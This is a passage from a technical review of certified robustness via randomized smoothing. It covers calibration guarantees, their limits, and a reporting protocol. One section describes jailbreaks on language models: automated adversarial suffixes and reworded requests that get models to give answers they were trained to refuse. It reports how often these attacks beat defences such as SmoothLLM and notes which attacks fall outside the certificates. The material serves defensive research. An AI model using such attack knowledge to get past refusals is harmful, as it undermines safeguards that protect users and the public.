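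ProxC's reported error is 2.29%, against the limit of 5%. This figure evidently counts images that ProxC approved and the full certificate did not, since adding it to the 70.06% from full smoothing gives the 72.35% in the last row. Some of these images may be robust even though the full certificate couldn't establish it. The figure also appears to be for clean images, so 2.7% is the closer comparison.

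ProxC falls further behind full smoothing at larger radii. At radius 0.5 it approved 29.01% of images, compared with 54.65% for full smoothing, and at 0.75 it approved none. Meeting the stricter limit of 0.08% at radius 0.75 would take about 1,200 calibration images even with no false approvals, but the experiments used between 200 and 500.

### Why the calibration inputs must be new to the network

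Tuning a shared σ on training images affects only the scores, but calibrating ProxC on them removes the guarantee. The network has been fitted to its training images and not to future ones, so the two groups are not exchangeable. The full certificate will probably fail less often on training images than on new ones, so fewer training images could count as false approvals. For example, calibration could accept a threshold that gives false approvals on 2% of training images but 6% of new ones, which breaks the 5% limit.

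The proof also assumes that the smoothing noise does not depend on the calibration data, so a developer should choose σ on other images before calibrating λ. Choosing σ on the calibration images requires a correction like that of *Learn then Test*.

A variant called ProxC-H estimates each calibration image's approval probability from many noisy copies. This lets it apply the attacker's limit to each image separately, which approves more inputs. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, with a larger network, it approved 49.8% of images using 20,000 copies each, compared with 37.5% for the basic version. But using the same noise draws to search for λ and to check the limit would undermine the confidence bounds, as it does when a developer chooses σ that way.

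Zargarbashi and colleagues use the same remedy as for σ. They search for λ with one batch of draws, hold it fixed, and check the limit with a fresh batch. If the check fails, the test approves nothing.

Both batches can use the same calibration images. If the fresh noise confirms the limit, the chosen λ is, with high probability, at least as high as the threshold that conformal risk control would have picked from the exact probabilities on those images. The guarantee for that threshold then carries over to λ. This argument depends on the order of the thresholds, so it doesn't extend to comparing noise levels on the same images.

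### What an average guarantee leaves out

CERTIFY's guarantee holds for each image, but the ProxC guarantee is marginal. The test may therefore falsely approve some images almost every time, as long as such images are rare.

Zargarbashi and colleagues measured how much the error varies between classes on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.12, the limit for clean images was 2.97%, and the average error over all classes was 2.80%. Four of the ten classes exceeded the limit. The error was highest for trucks, at 3.46%, and lowest for dogs, at 2.08%.

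The differences are larger among approved images, which are the ones a user relies on. For deer, 12.4% of approvals were false, meaning that the full certificate did not support them, compared with 3.8% for ships. The overall share was about 6%, above the 5% tolerance, because τ limits false approvals as a share of all inputs and the test approved fewer than half of them. Calibrating a separate threshold for each class would even out the errors, but it would require at least 33 images per class at this radius, and many more for a stable threshold.

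The result also varies with the calibration set. Over 500 random sets of 500 images each, the error at radius 0.12 had a mean of 2.80% and a standard deviation of 0.76 points. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, about four in ten sets gave a threshold whose error exceeded the 2.97% limit. With 5,000 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.34 points but the mean rose to 2.96%, so nearly half of the sets would exceed the limit, though by less. A developer who wants assurance about one calibration set needs a method like *Learn then Test*, and will have to accept fewer approvals.

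Finally, the guarantee assumes that the attacker can alter each image within the radius but cannot choose which images arrive. It does not cover someone who submits only pictures of deer, submits only pictures with scores near the threshold, or keeps resubmitting a falsely labelled image until the single noise draw favours it. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses where a small error rate is tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs to send for full certification.

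### SmoothLLM and the fragility of known attacks

ProxC uses calibration data to describe ordinary inputs, and still relies on the smoothing theorem to bound what an attacker can do to them. Several defences for language models instead use data to describe the attacks.

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model give a harmful answer that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks add a suffix to the prompt, a string of seemingly random characters found by automated search. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) noticed in *SMOOTHLLM* that these suffixes stop working when a few of their characters change. Their defence makes N copies of each prompt, replaces q% of the characters in each copy at random, and runs the model on every copy. An automated judge labels each response as harmful or harmless, and the system returns a response that has the majority label. Without a defence,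 the suffix attack succeeded on 98% of prompts against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, two open models from 2023. When the defence used more than six copies and scattered the replacements through the prompt, the attack succeeded on less than 1% of prompts for both models.

The guarantee assumes that each suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if k or more characters of the suffix change and succeeds otherwise. Let s be the probability that a random copy has at least k changed characters in the suffix. The N copies are independent, so the number of copies on which the attack fails follows a binomial distribution with parameters N and s. The defence succeeds when that number is at least N/2.

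The table works this out for N = 10 and a prompt of 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix, which are the average lengths that Robey and colleagues used for Llama 2. (Their printed formula for s contains a wrong binomial coefficient, which the table corrects.)

| Characters replaced | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 5% | over 99.9% | 66% | practically 0% |
| q = 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

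At q = 5%, the guarantee falls from near certainty to nothing as k rises from 2 to 8. Extra copies would not help at k = 8, because when most copies fail, the vote fails too. The calculation is correct for a given k, but the proof does not determine k, and developers can only estimate it from attacks they have seen.

N and q have the same problem. Robey and colleagues write that for several of their figures they tried a range of values and reported the best combination. For their main comparison, they tried six values of N and five of q, and scored all 30 combinations on the same attacks used for the reported results. Selection bias cannot explain a drop from 98% to below 1%. But the results show how well the defence works with parameters that suit the attack, and a developer facing a new attack doesn't know what those are.

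A large q isn't a safe default either, because it damages ordinary prompts. With N = 20 and q = 5%, Llama 2's score on a set of common-sense questions fell from 76.7% to 64.3% when the replaced characters were scattered, and to 70.3% when they formed one block. Robey and colleagues reduce this loss with a variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote classifies it as harmless.

The paper's experiments include an attack that does not fit the assumption. It rewords the harmful request in ordinary language, which a reader or a model can usually understand even with a few wrong letters. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against the same defence, with N = 10 and q = 5%.

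| Model | Suffix attack: undefended | Suffix attack: defended | Rewording attack: undefended | Rewording attack: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 82% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The defence still helps against reworded attacks, though Robey and colleagues do not claim that their guarantee covers them. But a developer who had tested Vicuna only on suffix attacks would have expected about 1% of attacks to succeed, whereas 47% of the reworded attacks did.

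### Allowing a few altered attacks to succeed

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption directly. They created attacks from 500 harmful requests, changed different numbers of characters, and measured how often the attacks still worked. The success rate fell roughly exponentially but never reached zero. For suffix attacks on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, they fitted the curve

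success rate = 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This fitted curve levels off at 1.3%, so no value of k on it satisfies the original assumption. When the replaced characters form one block, the fitted curve levels off at 4.3%.

They therefore assume only that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε. An organisation chooses ε and then reads k off the curve, which gives k = 6 for ε = 5%. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence replaces 10%. They conclude that N = 10 copies are typically enough for the defence to succeed with probability 95%. By their formula, two copies are enough, because one copy defeats the attack with probability of about 93% and two with probability of about 99%.

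These high figures depend on using an average over many prompts for ε, which in the formula is the chance that the particular suffix under attack succeeds. If 5% of suffixes survive every change and the other 95% always fail, the average is 5%, but voting cannot stop the survivors, so the defence fails on 5% of prompts however many copies it makes. If instead every suffix had a 5% chance of surviving each change, ten copies would stop almost all of them. Measuring the success rate separately for each prompt would show which case is closer to the truth.

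Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the fitted curves may not apply to other attacks or models, and that a more robust attack would need a larger k. They tested only models with 7 billion parameters.

Conformal risk control could replace the fitted curve with a bound on the average failure rate. The bound would hold for future attacks that are exchangeable with the calibration attacks. Exchangeability is plausible for photographs from the same source, but attackers will look for prompts that work better than the ones the developer collected.

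### Two certificates from 2026

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) add a repair step in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. After randomly damaging each copy of the prompt, their method restores it to readable text, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing. This is meant to break the attack without giving the model garbled input. They tested the defence with attacks built from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests that SmoothLLM's developers also used.

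Their theorem applies to any defence that votes over altered copies. It guarantees a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if the model refuses each single copy with probability at least

½ + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)).

For N = 10 and ε = 5%, this is 0.89. An exact binomial calculation shows that about 0.70 is enough, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. The theorem is correct and shows how voting strengthens an existing majority, but it doesn't show that a new attack will meet the condition.

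To link the condition to the amount of damage q, they assume that the refusal rate rises by at least L for each unit of q. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but that term means a limit on how fast a function can change, not a minimum. The minimum slope is a separate assumption about attacks, like k in SmoothLLM. A rewording attack that survives both the damage and the repair would violate it.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, try to avoid such assumptions. Their method hides a random subset of the prompt's tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) and has the model classify what remains as safe or harmful. It repeats this many times and takes a vote. If an attacker replaces R tokens, some of the random samples hide all of them, so the attack does not affect those samples. The proof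 needs only ρ, the share of such samples, which can be calculated from the prompt's length, the number of visible tokens and R.

This is the same kind of guarantee as in image smoothing. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on 80% of the AdvBench requests, chose the share of visible tokens by grid search on validation data, and tested on the remaining requests and on JailbreakBench, a separate benchmark. As with a shared σ, none of these choices could invalidate a correct certificate.

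The error is in the condition for issuing a certificate. In the worst case, every sample that contains a replaced token switches from the right class to the wrong one. This can shrink the right class's lead, p_A − p_B, by up to 2(1 − ρ), so a certificate requires p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ) before the attack. The proof reaches this condition, but the theorem and the algorithm use p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ, a threshold that is too low by 1.

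The difference determines whether there is any certificate. When 70% of the tokens are visible, one replaced token appears in 70% of the samples, so ρ is 0.3. The lead would have to exceed 1.4, but it cannot exceed 1. The table compares the largest radius each condition could allow, given unanimous votes in the paper's 100,000 samples, with the median radius the paper reports.

| Visible tokens | Largest radius, condition from the proof | Largest radius, printed condition | Reported median radius |
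|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 90 | 28 |
| 30% | 1 | 26 | 21 |
| 50% | 0 | 13 | 15 |
| 70% | 0 | 7 | 8 |

At 50% and 70%, the reported medians exceed even what the printed condition allows. The paper also reports an average radius of 14.6 tokens under the suffix attack at its recommended setting of 70%. The proof does not support a radius of even one token at that setting, so these numbers are not certificates. The proof compares prompts of equal length, so it covers replaced tokens but not a suffix added to the end. The measured drop in the suffix attack's success rate, from 84.2% to 1.2%, is separate, empirical evidence that the defence works against that attack.

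A sound certificate for text is possible when the task is simpler. Zargarbashi and colleagues use a method by Huang and colleagues that deletes tokens at random and covers any combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to a fixed number, however the attacker chooses them. With a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics, it certified 89.3% of articles against one edit, 61.8% against three and 14.6% against five, which is still far fewer edits than a jailbreak makes when it rewords a whole request.

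## What do papers report, and what should they report?

To judge a certified accuracy, a reader needs to know how the researchers sampled the noise, which images they tested and how they chose the settings. Papers on randomized smoothing usually describe the sampling and the test images, but say little about the choice of settings.

### The standard results table

Cohen and colleagues set the pattern in 2019. They used noise levels of 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, took 100,000 draws, set α = 0.001, and reported the best score at each radius in one table. Later papers kept most of these choices, even when they changed the rest of the method.

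Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a publicly available diffusion model in front of an ordinary image classifier and trained neither further. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%, 14 points above the previous best. They used only the three usual noise levels for a fair comparison, although the diffusion model could have handled others without retraining. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept the diffusion model but fine-tuned the classifier. For each training image, they searched for noise that still misled the classifier after denoising, and trained on the result.

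In the table, "not stated" means the paper's main text doesn't give the value. The last row covers a paper on deterministic certified training, which has no σ, n or α.

| Paper | Settings compared | Calibration data | Test images | n | α | Own σ for each radius? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 4 on CIFAR-10, 3 on ImageNet | not stated | 10,000 CIFAR-10, 500 ImageNet | 100,000 | 0.001 | yes |
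| Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 640 on CIFAR-10, 24 on ImageNet | not stated | 10,000 CIFAR-10, 500 ImageNet | not stated | 0.001 | yes |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 3 noise levels | not stated | 10,000 CIFAR-10, 1,000 ImageNet | 100,000 CIFAR-10, 10,000 ImageNet | not stated | yes |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 3 noise levels on CIFAR-10, 2 on ImageNet | not stated | 500 CIFAR-10, 100 ImageNet | 10,000 | 0.001 | yes |
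| Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 | 300 trials per method | test set; 20% of training images in a rerun | 10,000 CIFAR-10 | – | – | – |

None of the four smoothing papers names a calibration set. The best σ they report for each radius is evidently the one that scored highest on the test images, so those images served as the calibration data. Choosing among three or four noise levels this way adds little selection bias. By contrast, Wong and Kolter report holding out 1,000 training images, and Zargarbashi and colleagues describe their calibration images because their method's guarantee depends on them.

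The problem extends beyond smoothing. Kaulen and colleagues found that most papers on certified training report neither the objective of their tuning nor the procedure. According to their survey, researchers have mostly adjusted settings by hand until one configuration compared well with the best published result. Readers therefore can't tell how many settings the researchers tried, and the researchers may not have kept count.

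### Settings that look standard but differ

Two papers can both follow the certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues and still report results that are not directly comparable, because they use different numbers of draws. Carlini and colleagues cite this procedure but use 10,000 draws on ImageNet, a tenth of the original number. At σ = 1.00 and the usual α, they can then certify an image at radius 3.0 only if it has at most 3 dissenting votes in 10,000. With 100,000 draws it could have about 100, more than three times the share. Carlini and colleagues certify 13.1% of images at this radius, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method in their table. They suspect that the denoiser adds false details when the noise is heavy, but the smaller number of draws may explain part of the gap.

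The number of test images varies even more. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 74% of their 100 ImageNet images at radius 0.5, with a 95% margin of error of 8.6 points. They measured 68% for a classifier fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images. Even if both classifiers were tested on the same 100 images, the six-point lead would be significant at the 5% level only if the second certified no image that the first missed. If the first alone certified seven images and the second alone certified one, the difference would not be significant.

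The 74% that Hedayatnia and colleagues report is only 3 points above the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues published. When Hedayatnia and colleagues ran the Carlini method, they got 62%, with a smaller classifier and without σ = 0.25. Using the same classifier for both methods is the right way to compare training procedures, but it doesn't establish 74% as a record.

The average certified radius (ACR) can be computed over all images or only the correctly classified ones. The usual definition includes all images and counts misclassified ones as zero. Hedayatnia and colleagues give that formula, but on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 they report an ACR of 0.658 for a classifier with 76.4% clean accuracy. With 10,000 draws no radius can exceed 0.80, so by that formula the ACR cannot exceed 0.764 × 0.80, or 0.61. The published value is consistent with an average over only the correctly classified images.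 Counting errors as zero gives about 0.503 for the new method and 0.491 for the fine-tuned baseline, which reduces the lead from 0.037 to 0.012.

### A reporting protocol

Four of the items below come from published recommendations, adapted to smoothing where necessary.

1. Name the calibration data and the objective. Kaulen and colleagues criticise both tuning on test images and leaving the objective unstated. Without the objective, a reader can't tell whether a low clean accuracy is a weakness of the method or a choice its developers made.
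2. Give the full curve of certified accuracy for every σ, including clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues ask for results across the whole trade-off, and these curves are the nearest equivalent for smoothing. A table of the best score at each radius mixes several classifiers.
3. Tune the baselines as much as the new method. Kaulen and colleagues give every method the same number of trials, because otherwise part of the difference reflects the effort spent on tuning.
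4. State the hardware, the computing time and how far the work can run in parallel. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend this so that users can tell whether a method suits their equipment. For example, smoothing needs many runs of the model but can split them over any number of graphics cards, whereas interval methods typically need a single pass and a lot of memory.

The other four follow from the statistics.

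5. State the grid and the number of settings tried, including abandoned ones. Any limit on selection bias depends on that number.
6. Freeze the settings before certifying the test images. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a classifier chosen without them.
7. Give a confidence interval for the finite test set. With a few hundred images, sampling error is usually the largest error in the score.
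8. Say whether the guarantee is pointwise or marginal. A user whose attacker can choose which inputs to submit can't rely on an average.

A developer who freezes the settings can still publish test curves for every σ. The developer names one σ as the main result before certifying the test images at all the σ values. The interval for each curve is valid on its own, but not if the curve is chosen afterwards because it has the best results.

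One interval can also account for false certificates. Let z be the share of the population on which the smoothed classifier really is correct and robust at radius r, and q the probability that CERTIFY reports this for a random image. CERTIFY errs on at most a share α of the remaining images, so q is at most z + (1 − z)α. Rearranging gives

z ≥ (q − α)/(1 − α).

A lower confidence bound on q therefore gives one on z. At α = 0.001 the adjustment is at most 0.1 points, so a developer can compute an ordinary binomial interval and reduce its lower limit slightly.

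### A completed example

Suppose a team has invented a training method for CIFAR-10 with one extra setting, a weight that controls how strongly training rewards stable predictions. All the numbers here are made up except the certification speed, 15 seconds per 100,000 draws, which Cohen and colleagues reported.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Calibration data | 1,000 images held out of the training set |
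| Objective | highest certified accuracy at radius 0.5, with clean accuracy of at least 70% |
| Grid | σ of 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, with four weights each: 12 settings, none abandoned |
| Calibration sampling | 10,000 draws per image, vote shares projected to 100,000 |
| Chosen setting | σ = 0.25, calibration score 53.6%; frozen before testing |
| Test images | 2,000, drawn at random from the test set |
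| Test sampling | fresh noise, n₀ = 100, n = 100,000, α = 0.001 |
| Certified accuracy at 0.5 | 52.0% (95% interval 49.8% to 54.2%) |
| Clean accuracy | 78.0% (95% interval 76.1% to 79.8%) |
| Baseline | training with Gaussian noise; three noise levels and four learning rates, 12 settings, same calibration and test images; 47.0% at radius 0.5 |
| Difference | 5.0 points (95% interval 3.4 to 6.6) |
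| Certification time | 43 hours on one graphics card; can be split over any number |
| Guarantee | pointwise, for Euclidean perturbations of pixel values between 0 and 1 |

The team also publishes the test curves. For each σ, the table uses the weight that did best on the calibration images.

| σ | Clean | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (main result) | 78.0% | 66.1% | 52.0% | 34.8% | 0% | 0% |
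| 0.50 | 67.6% | 60.2% | 51.2% | 41.5% | 31.9% | 16.7% |
| 1.00 | 48.9% | 44.3% | 39.1% | 34.0% | 28.8% | 19.6% |

The team should report the 52.0% rather than the calibration score of 53.6%. If it had instead picked the best of the 12 settings on the test images, it could still have given a valid interval by widening all 12 intervals so that they held simultaneously. This would have increased the margin of error from 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points.

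The interval for the difference is narrower than the two separate intervals suggest, because both classifiers were tested on the same images. The new method certified 190 images that the baseline did not, and the baseline certified 90 that the new method did not. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for two independent samples of this size.

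These intervals don't account for variation between training seeds, so a claim about the training method itself would require retraining both winning configurations with new seeds.

The entry for the guarantee needs some explanation for users. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already altered the input. They worry that the word "certified" leads users to neglect other security measures, and they want researchers to describe the guarantee's limits as well as its size.

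### The objection from cost

Certification is already slow, and the protocol requires more of it. With a diffusion model, the extra computation can take days. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that certifying one ImageNet image with 10,000 draws takes 553 seconds of denoising and 11 seconds of classification. At that speed, calibrating one noise level on 500 images would take 78 hours.

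Calibration needs less precision than the final test, so it can use fewer images and noise draws. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second. At that rate, certifying the full test set with 100,000 draws per image takes about 337 hours for each noise level, or 1,010 hours for three. Calibrating all three on 500 images with 10,000 draws per image adds 5 hours, or half a per cent. In the invented example, calibration took 10 of the 43 hours. Scoring all 24 settings of the two methods on the test images with 100,000 draws would have taken 200 hours.

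Developers can also share work between settings. If several candidate classifiers use the same denoiser and σ, the developer can denoise each noisy copy once and run all the classifiers on it. At the speeds Zhang and colleagues report, each additional classifier adds 11 seconds per image instead of 564. Reusing the denoised copies is safe as long as the final certification uses fresh draws.

Trying more noise levels also takes less compute now, because one diffusion model can denoise at every level, so adding a σ to the grid requires no further training. Carlini and colleagues compared denoisers trained at a single noise level with one trained on the full range. On CIFAR-10, the full-range denoiser gave higher clean accuracy at all three noise levels tested: 85.5% instead of 79.0% at σ = 0.25, 72.3% instead of 60.1% at 0.50, and 44.8% instead of 35.5% at 1.00.

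It is harder to reduce the computation needed to retune baselines, since retuning usually means training more networks. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that fair evaluation of certified training may be limited to groups with large computing resources. They found that cutting verification time did less harm than cutting the number of tuning trials. On CIFAR-10, lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left their Pareto fronts unchanged and reduced verification from 1,311 to 208 hours for one method and from 1,585 to 227 for another. A team with little computing time can still give the new method and the baseline 12 trials each. Both methods may score below their best, but the comparison is fairer than giving the new method 300 trials and running the baseline with one unchanged configuration.

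### The objection from older tables

A team that follows the protocol may also find its results hard to compare with older ones. If every earlier paper lists the best σ at each radius, a single frozen classifier will look worse at most radii, even if the new method is better. This puts the team at a disadvantage because, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge, publishing conventions favour record results.

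The team can also publish the old kind of row, which takes the highest value in each column. For the invented curves, these values are 78.0%, 66.1%, 52.0%, 41.5%, 31.9% and 19.6%. If the grid includes the usual three noise levels and the team uses the usual n and α, this row is as comparable with the rows in older papers as those rows are with each other. However, readers can't recover the separate curves from the best scores.

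Older tables are also less reliable than the objection assumes, because numbers lose their context when researchers copy them. Carlini and colleagues list Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy of 43% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 beside a clean accuracy of 75%. In the original tables, the classifier that scored 43% had a clean accuracy of 66%, and none had 75%. Hedayatnia and colleagues repeat the pairing of 43% with 75%.

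Carlini and colleagues report that SmoothAdv scores 57.6% at radius 0.5 without extra training data and 63.4% with it. Hedayatnia and colleagues list only the 63.4% and don't mention the extra data. The omission makes their own method, which scored 62.8%, appear worse than SmoothAdv at that radius.

Publishing the vote count and predicted class for every test image would prevent most of these problems. With the counts, as with the distribution of p_A, anyone could recompute the score for another radius or number of draws. They could also compute the ACR under either definition. If two teams certified the same images, a reader could compare their classifiers image by image, as in the invented example. For 10,000 images and three noise levels, the file would have 30,000 short lines.
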